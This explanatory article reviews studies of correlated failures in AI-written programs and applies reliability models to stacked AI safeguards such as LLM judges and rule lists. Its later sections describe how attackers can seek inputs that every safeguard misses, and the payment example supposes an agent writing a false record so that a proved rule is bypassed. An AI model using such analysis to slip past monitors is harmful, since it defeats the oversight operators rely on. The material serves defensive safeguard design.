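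The starting figure of 0.88 is hard to reconcile with the other counts. Of all the programs generated, 40% passed every test and 19% passed the basic tests but failed others, so only about two-thirds of the included programs were fully correct. The difference may arise because 0.88 is an average over problems, but Nogueira and colleagues do not explain it. The shares in the table are more informative than the absolute reliabilities because they account for differences in quality between the programs.

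Pairs of models varied widely. The least correlated pair was GPT-OSS, a model whose weights OpenAI has published, and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. Five versions drawn from these two achieved 69% of the possible gain. But the most reliable mixture, GPT-OSS with GPT-4.1 mini, solved 97% of problems, while GPT-OSS alone solved 98%. Anyone who knew which model was best would have gained nothing by adding another, which favors one good version in the old debate over whether to use one or several.

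Nogueira and colleagues read about 650 faulty programs by hand. In one problem, which depends on where values lie on a grid, 34 partly correct programs showed 16 different patterns of failure. Most had the same underlying fault: they used totals such as the size of the grid and ignored the layout. Programs can therefore share a misconception but fail on different inputs. In another problem, many programs counted one step at a time where a direct formula existed, and all of them ran out of time on the same large inputs. The strongest models did not make that mistake.

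Nogueira and colleagues argue that contest problems are a best case for independence, because their specifications are clear and allow only one right answer. But they dropped the problems that most models solved, which made their sample less favorable to independence by concentrating it on problems where programs fail often. Their percentages are therefore a guide to how failures overlap on hard problems, but weak evidence of how reliable AI-written software is in general.

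### Pairs of AI programs and pairs of human ones

The third study, *Effectiveness of LLM-based Software Diversity for Reliability Improvement* (Almeida, Gashi and colleagues, July 2026), compares AI programs with a large number of human ones. It returns to the UVa Online Judge, where van der Meulen and Revilla had found their thousands of programs, and uses three of its problems: finding the longest sequence, as described earlier (3n + 1), deciding whether one number divides the factorial of another (Factovisors), and counting how often each prime appears in a factorial (Factors and Factorials). Fourteen models wrote 24,800 programs for each problem in C, C++, Java and Pascal. The human programs were written before language models came into use.

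Almeida and colleagues measured the improvement ratio for 1-out-of-2 pairs by dividing the average pfd of single programs by the average pfd of pairs. If failures were independent, the ratio would be 1 divided by the pfd, or 10,000 for programs with a pfd of 10⁻⁴. They calculated it at several levels of reliability, using van der Meulen's method of discarding the worst programs.

| Problem | Average pfd of one program | Human pairs | AI pairs | One human, one AI | If independent |
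|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3n + 1 | 10⁻⁴ | 168 | 3,345 | 6,342 | 10,000 |
| Factovisors | 10⁻⁵ | 212 | 119 | 407 | 100,000 |

Pairs of AI programs did much better than pairs of human programs on the first problem and worse on the second. Pairs with one human and one AI program did best on both. At some levels of reliability on 3n + 1, these mixed pairs did better than they would have if their programs had failed independently. Their failures were negatively correlated, which Littlewood and Miller had shown to be possible.

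Ratios at the reliable end should be interpreted with great caution because very few faulty programs remain there. At a pfd of 10⁻⁵, the ratios that Almeida and colleagues report for Factors and Factorials almost exactly match the numbers of perfect programs in each pool.

| Pool | Programs with no failures | Reported improvement ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Human, all languages | 2,091 | 2,093 |
| AI, all languages | 1,205 | 1,206 |
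| Human, C only | 896 | 897 |
| AI, C only | 383 | 384 |

This happens when a draw can pick the same program twice. Suppose a pool of 897 programs contains 896 perfect ones and one faulty one. One random draw picks the faulty program with probability 1 in 897, and two draws both pick it with probability 1 in 897 × 897. A pair therefore fails together 897 times less often than a single program fails, whatever the fault is. The human pool leads 2,093 to 1,206 only because it contained more perfect programs. Similarly, the AI pool for 3n + 1 contains 11,503 perfect programs and scores about 11,500 at a pfd of 10⁻⁷.

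Under this method, a single pool of N programs can never show a ratio above N, so its distance from the independence line at very low pfds is not a reliable measure of dependence. Pairs that combine two pools, such as one human and one AI program, cannot contain the same program twice, which may explain part of their lead. Almeida and colleagues report a ratio of 2.9 million for pairs of human programs and programs from open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. They call this figure deceptive because nearly all of the pair's reliability comes from the human program.

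The failure rates for individual tests are better evidence, since each one estimates θ for a whole population. On 3n + 1, about 43% of human programs failed on 3,725 of the 5,000 tests, while programs from commercial models failed on the same tests about 2.5% of the time. Exactly 3,725 of the tests give the larger limit first, so the programs that failed them probably assumed that the limits always come in ascending order. Programs from the open-weight models often failed on these tests too. Commercial AI programs and human ones combine usefully on this problem because the commercial models rarely make this mistake.

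The opposite happened on Factors and Factorials. Nearly all of the 99 tests were fairly easy for the human programs, but more than a fifth of the AI programs failed almost every test. Almeida and colleagues suspect that the cause was the exact layout of the output, which the models may have misread in the same way. Adding more AI versions, however many, would not have helped much on this problem.

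Raising the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's choices are, from 0.5 to 1.5 cut the number of usable Factovisors programs from 3,723 to 1,964 but made the rest more varied. At the highest setting, pairs of AI programs failed 3.5 times less often than single programs on 3n + 1, 4.7 times less often on Factovisors and 1.15 times less often on Factors and Factorials. These figures include the unreliable programs, so they avoid the problem of pools with only one or two faults left. They are also closer to the result from the launch problem, where the average AI pair failed about seven times less often than the average AI program.

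### How the three studies compare

| | Ron and colleagues | Nogueira and colleagues | Almeida and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems | 1, from 1986 | 224 contest problems | 3 contest problems |
| AI programs | 48 tested | 900 generated per problem | 24,800 generated per problem |
| Tests per problem | 1,000,000 | About 31 | 99 or 5,000 |
| Models | 23, many recent | 12, mostly small or older | 14, mostly open-weight |
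| System | Majority of three | Majority of three or five | 1-out-of-2 |
| Effect of mixing languages | None | Small | Large for some pairs |

All three studies found that AI-written programs fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent, and that a second or third version still helps on average. They also found that a few misconceptions, each common to many programs, account for many of the shared failures. The number of tests limited which faults each study could detect. With 31 tests per problem, Nogueira and colleagues would almost always have missed a mistake as rare as the circle error, so their results concern faults that show up often.

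The studies disagree most about programming languages. On 3n + 1, Almeida and colleagues report a ratio of 44,378 for one C++ program and one Java program at a pfd of 5 × 10⁻⁵, compared with 4,790 for pairs from the combined AI pool. They conclude that using different languages leads models to build different solutions. However, 44,378 is more than twice the ratio expected if the programs failed independently, and a single pool of about 11,500 programs could not have reached it, so the comparison favours the mixed pair. The other two studies do not have this problem and found little or no benefit, so changing the language looks like a weak way to make AI programs fail differently.

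The evidence for using different models is stronger. In the contest problems, it raised the share of the possible gain from about 25% to 44%, and Nogueira and colleagues found that stronger models had more distinctive failures. But several programs from one strong model still failed together, and the circle mistake appeared in programs from at most four of the five harnesses, each of which ran different models. Pairing a human program with an AI one looks even more promising, but the evidence comes from three small problems and people who worked without AI help. Programmers who use AI to write their versions may lose this advantage.

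Newer models make fewer mistakes, but it is not yet known whether their remaining mistakes overlap less. None of the three studies covers models released after the middle of 2026, and no later study seems to have repeated the test with stronger ones. In *PatchyBFT*, Vogel, Berger and Kapitza (2026) called it an open question whether different models can write code that fails independently. They used several models to rewrite up to 65% of the code in programs that keep copies of a service in agreement. Because they could not count on independence, they checked that the rewritten code and the compiled program both differed from the original. This check cannot rule out shared failures, because the contest programs often failed on the same tests even when their code looked different. In a small trial, the models removed all three known bugs from the code they rewrote without being told about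 them.

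## What the models imply for learned AI safeguards

A learned safeguard is a trained model that blocks or flags harmful inputs, outputs or actions of an AI system, for example by checking each command before a coding agent runs it. Developers often install two or more, hoping that one will stop what another misses. If any one of them can block, harm gets through only when all of them miss it. Two such safeguards therefore form a 1-out-of-2 system, and the models of coincident failure apply to them.

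Littlewood and Strigini (2004), in *Redundancy and Diversity in Security*, had already applied the same formulas to intrusion detectors, which watch computer networks for attacks. They defined θ(x) as the probability that a detector misses attack x. *Robust and Safe Traffic Sign Recognition using N-version with Weighted Voting* (2025), which covers systems that read road signs, uses the term "N-version machine learning" for running several different trained models together.

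### Matching the terms

| Term | In software | In learned safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Demand | A situation the program must handle | An input or action to be screened |
| Version | One complete program | One trained safeguard |
| Method | The constraints a team works under | The data, base model and training recipe |
| Failure | A wrong result | A miss |
| θ(x) | The chance that a program written by the method fails on x | The chance that a safeguard trained by the method misses x |

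A base model is a general-purpose model that developers adapt for a narrower job. The miss rate corresponds to the pfd. It covers only harmful demands, just as the pfd of a reactor's protection system covers only the occasions when the reactor should trip.

Eckhardt and Lee's model treats each program as a random draw from an imagined population of those a team might have written. This assumption fits learned safeguards better than it fits programs. Training usually starts from random numbers and takes the examples in random order, so running the same training procedure twice actually draws two different safeguards from one population.

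Independent development is harder to achieve for learned safeguards than for conventional programs. Two teams of programmers may have read the same textbooks, but two safeguards adapted from one base model share most of what they have learned. The formulas still work if the base model counts as part of the method, because the inputs it handles badly then have high values of θ. Buying safeguards from different companies doesn't guarantee independence. *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World* (2026) warns that models from different sources can share training data, design choices and evaluation pipelines. Of the 48 AI-written programs that Ron and colleagues tested, 18 shared one geometric mistake.

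A safeguard also has no exact specification. It learns what counts as harmful from labelled examples, and people disagree about labels. In *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, Yang (2026) tested safeguards for AI agents partly on cases that a second person had relabelled. The new labels differed from the originals on 31 of 224 cases, and Yang excluded those 31 from the test. A wrong label in training data acts like a mistake in a specification, because every safeguard trained on it can learn the same mistake.

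Littlewood and Strigini expected detectors to miss attacks more often than programs fail, because even a detector without bugs can miss an attack that its clues do not reveal. A deployed model's version can also change without notice, so a miss rate measured in the laboratory may be for a model that is no longer in use. Yang requested one version of a language model from its provider and received a different one in 50 of 112 batches of tests.

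### Counting joint misses

Yang ran five safeguards on 560 harmful actions that an AI agent might propose. Four were "judges", general language models that read an action and return a verdict. The fifth was a fixed list of 174 rules that match patterns in the text of the action.

| Pair | Misses of each alone | Both miss, if independent | Both miss, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two judges | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |
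| Fixed rules and one judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |

Multiplying the separate miss rates gives nearly the true joint miss rate for the rules and the judge, but only about a fifth of it for the two judges. When one of those judges missed an action, the other missed it about half the time. The separate miss rates would not have shown this difference, so to measure what a second safeguard adds, an operator has to run both on the same cases and count the joint misses.

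Two safeguards built from the same recipe follow the Eckhardt–Lee model, so on average a pair misses at least as many cases together as independence predicts. Two built from different recipes follow the Littlewood–Miller model, where the covariance can be positive or negative. Text patterns and language models are very different methods, and their covariance was close to zero on Yang's 560 actions. But on another collection, where every safeguard missed most cases, the pairs that included the rules were only about halfway between complete overlap and independence.

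Combining language models from different companies may achieve much less than combining a model with rules. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected from random choice among the three wrong options. Models from the same company agreed more often. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

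This figure covers only questions that both models got wrong, so it is not a joint miss rate. A safeguard that either blocks or allows has only one way to miss, so two that miss the same input always give the same wrong answer. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) uses a measure closer to what an operator needs. It compares how often two models agree with how often they would agree by chance, given their accuracy. Independent models score 0 and models that always agree score 1. On yes-or-no verdicts, Yang's two judges would score about 0.43.

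Goel and colleagues found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable, much as van der Meulen and Revilla had found with more reliable human-written programs. Neither Goel's team nor Kim's tested safeguards, so their results are a reason to measure how often safeguards miss the same cases, but they don't provide an estimate of that rate.

Lowering one safeguard's miss rate may not help the whole set catch more. When Yang added rules for cloud services, the rule list's miss rate fell from 13.9% to 11.1%. But for every group of three judges, the longer list caught no more of the actions all three had missed than the original list did. A crude list of 50 patterns missed 86% of harmful actions, yet it caught a few that three judges had all missed.

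The results also depend on what counts as a miss. Some judges could refer an action to a person, and one did so on 47 of the 560 actions. Yang found that counting these referrals as misses instead of catches reversed five conclusions. The right way to count them depends on what happens next, as in the dispute over systems that produce no output, because a referral stops the harm only if somebody reviews the action before it takes effect.

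### False alarms and majority votes

Suppose either of two safeguards can block a request, and each wrongly blocks 1% of harmless requests. Together they wrongly block between 1% and 2%, depending on how often they make the same mistake. More overlap in their errors means that fewer harmless requests are blocked but more harmful ones get through.

Adding a second safeguard can block many more harmless requests than harmful ones, because harmful requests are usually a small minority. Suppose a service receives a million requests a day, of which 100 are harmful, and a second safeguard cuts the share of harmful requests missed from 9% to 6%. It stops three more harmful requests a day and may block up to 10,000 more harmless ones.

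Most learned filters give each request a score and block it if the score passes a threshold. An operator can catch more harm with a single filter by lowering the threshold, but this also causes more false alarms. A second filter is worth adding only if the pair misses fewer harmful requests than a single filter that blocks as many harmless ones. N-version programming involves the same choice between building several versions and building one good one.

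Requiring both safeguards to agree before blocking an action reduces false alarms but increases misses. Under this rule, Yang's two judges would miss 15.9% of harmful actions, compared with 10.5% for either judge alone.

A majority vote among safeguards can miss more harmful requests than a single safeguard. Suppose 90% of harmful requests are of a familiar kind that 1% of the filters from a recipe miss, and the other 10% are of an unfamiliar kind that 80% of the filters miss.

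| Arrangement | Misses | Misses, if independent |
|---|---|---|
| One filter | 8.9% | – |
| Two filters, either can block | 6.4% | 0.8% |
| Three filters, any can block | 5.1% | 0.07% |
| Three filters, majority vote | 9.0% | 2.2% |

A vote among filters fails on unfamiliar requests because most filters miss them, just as a vote among software versions fails on hard inputs. Values of θ above one half looked extreme for software, but they are plausible for safeguards facing inputs unlike their training examples. For example, every safeguard missed most cases in one of Yang's collections.

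Voting among language models has the same weakness on ordinary questions. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, although at least one model was right on 98.4%. The best single model scored 90.5%. Comparing the vote with the best model is a strict test, because an operator may not know in advance which model is best. The vote may still have beaten the average model.

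### When an attacker chooses the demands

The models assume a fixed demand profile. This is reasonable for a reactor, because nobody chooses pipe and pump failures to exploit weak points in the protection system. People who want to get past a safeguard, however, look for its weak points. Littlewood and Strigini argue that probability still applies, because the defender does not know what attackers will try or when they will succeed. But the profile changes once somebody finds a gap, since attackers may then use it repeatedly until the defender closes it.

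In the five-demand example, a random pair of programs fails with probability 0.0037 in ordinary use. If an attacker always sends the fourth demand, which 70% of programs get wrong, both fail with probability 0.7² = 0.49, about 130 times higher. Testing on ordinary demands would not have revealed this higher failure rate.

The figure of 0.49 applies to an attacker who does not know which two programs the defender has installed. In 58% of the possible pairs, both programs fail together on at least one demand. An attacker who can keep trying would eventually find that demand and then succeed every time. Against such an attacker, the rarity of a shared failure in ordinary use protects the system only until someone finds it.

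*Estimating worst case failure dependency with partial knowledge of the difficulty function* (Bishop and Strigini, 2014) gives a limit that holds whatever inputs an attacker sends. Under any demand profile, the average failure probability of a pair is at most that of a single version multiplied by the highest value of θ. In the five-demand example that value is 0.7, so a second program removes at least 30% of failures on average. If every safeguard built from a recipe misses the same input, the highest value is 1 and a second safeguard may add nothing. The limit is an average over pairs, so a particular pair can do worse.

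Littlewood and Strigini recommend measuring detectors separately on each category of attack, because attackers control the mix of categories. Suppose safeguard A misses 2% of requests for help with fraud and 30% of requests for help with harassment, while B misses 25% and 3%. The pair misses at most 2% of the fraud requests and 3% of the harassment requests, so no mix of the two categories can raise its miss rate above 3%. But this limit holds only while the requests in each category resemble the tested ones, and attackers can also choose unusual requests within a category.

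A profile can also shift without an attacker. Yang's rules missed 6.1% of harmful actions in a collection their developers had used to repair them. They missed 52.9% in a new collection, which came from areas the rules did not target but was not designed to defeat them. Yang warns that the near-independence of the rules and the judges is no evidence that they protect against someone who aims at the actions both miss.

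### Estimating difficulty by training many safeguards

Developers of safeguards can estimate θ, whereas managers of programming teams never have enough programs to do so. A small safeguard can take little compute to train, so a developer can train 100 with one recipe, varying the random starting point and the sample of training examples, and run them all on the same test cases. The share that miss a case is an estimate of θ for that case.

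If k of n safeguards miss a case, the share of pairs in which both miss it is

k(k − 1) / (n(n − 1))

If θ is the probability that a safeguard trained with a given recipe misses a particular case, the fraction of safeguard pairs in which both miss that case estimates θ². For example, if 30 of 100 safeguards miss a case, the estimate is 0.088. Averaging these estimates over all the harmful test cases gives the joint miss rate of an average pair, without assuming that the two fail independently. To compare two recipes, the developer trains many safeguards with each and averages θA × θB over the same cases. The developer can then measure the covariance between θA and θB before choosing a design.

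The developer can also look for a good pair instead of accepting an average one. A hundred safeguards make 4,950 pairs, and some will have far fewer joint misses than others. But luck partly determines which pair does best, so that pair needs another test on new cases.

Bishop and Strigini estimated θ from about 3,000 contest programs that people wrote for one simple problem. The estimates ranged only from 0.10 to 0.23 across the inputs, so their formula implies that an average pair would fail at most 17% more often than independence predicts, whatever the mix of those inputs. That limit does not carry over to a recipe whose safeguards nearly always stop common requests and usually miss a few rare ones, because θ varies far more across those requests.

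The estimates of θ have limits:

- If all 100 safeguards catch a case, the developer can be 95% confident only that θ is below about 3% for that case.
- The estimates cover only what varied between training runs. If all 100 safeguards start from one base model, the results show where safeguards built on that model are weak, but not whether another base model would be weak in the same places.
- A harmful case that the testers wrongly labelled harmless never counts as a miss, even if every safeguard lets it through.
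- The test cases are a sample, and an attacker can send something outside it.

The method also requires access to the training process. An operator who rents a general language model as a judge, as Yang did, has only one version and cannot train others the same way. The operator can still count joint misses for particular judges, but cannot learn how typical those counts are.

### A fixed rule beside a learned filter

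A possibly perfect channel would remove much of the difficulty with attackers. Littlewood and Rushby's product bound multiplies one channel's pfd by the other's pnp, the probability that the other channel contains a critical fault. A learned filter that has missed even one harmful request in testing is known to be imperfect, so its pnp is 1. The bound for two such filters is therefore no lower than the pfd of one alone.

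A simple rule can serve as the possibly perfect channel. Suppose an AI agent makes payments, a learned filter checks each one for fraud, and separate software refuses any payment above £500. The rule is exact, and the code is short enough for a programmer to prove that it enforces the rule. If the filter misses 5% of fraudulent payments above £500 and the software's probability of not being perfect (pnp) is 1%, then on average at most 0.05% of those payments go through.

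An attacker can also weaken this bound less than a miss rate. Someone who learns to get payments past the filter can raise its miss rate to 100%, but the rule's pnp stays at 1% because choosing different payments cannot put a fault into the code. The bound therefore rises to at most 1%, so there is at least a 99% chance that no fraudulent payment above £500 ever goes through, however many the attacker tries.

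*SAGE* (2026), a design for guarding generative AI, similarly separates what is proved from what is measured. It proves the structural rule that no classifier or monitor, even a faulty one, can authorize a disclosure on its own, while the detectors' miss rates have to be measured. *SAGE* also includes a result like Littlewood and Rushby's common-fault term C, for an event that can weaken every detector at once. If that event has a probability of 1% and the detectors otherwise miss 5% each, independently, the bound on the probability that two detectors both miss is about 1.25%, and adding more detectors cannot bring it below 1%.

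The £500 rule doesn't cover smaller payments, so only the filter can stop a fraudulent payment of £400. The rule also stops honest payments above the limit, so the operator needs another way to approve those. As with aircraft monitors, the code may implement the rule perfectly even though the rule doesn't match the danger.

A rule can be fixed without being possibly perfect. Yang's 174 rules give the same verdict on the same text every time, and anyone can read them. But they are meant to identify harmful actions by their wording, and nobody can state exactly which wordings are harmful, so a programmer has no complete specification to check them against. They also missed harmful actions in testing, so their pnp is already 1. They can still be useful alongside a judge, but the evidence for that has to come from how often the rules and the judge miss the same harmful action.

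The rule and the filter may also depend on the same information. *The Illusion of Independent Quorums* (He and Yu, 2026), a study of groups of AI reviewers that approve changes to computer systems, proves that a single bad source can expose any number of reviewers to the same error if they all rely on it, even if each reviewer is a different model. In the payment example, both the rule and the filter might read the amount from a record the agent wrote. If the record shows £50 and the agent sends £5,000, the rule works exactly as its programmer proved and the payment still goes through. The assessor has to count this possibility in C, where it could easily outweigh the 0.05%. The operator can prevent this by having the rule read the amount from the bank's own payment instruction.
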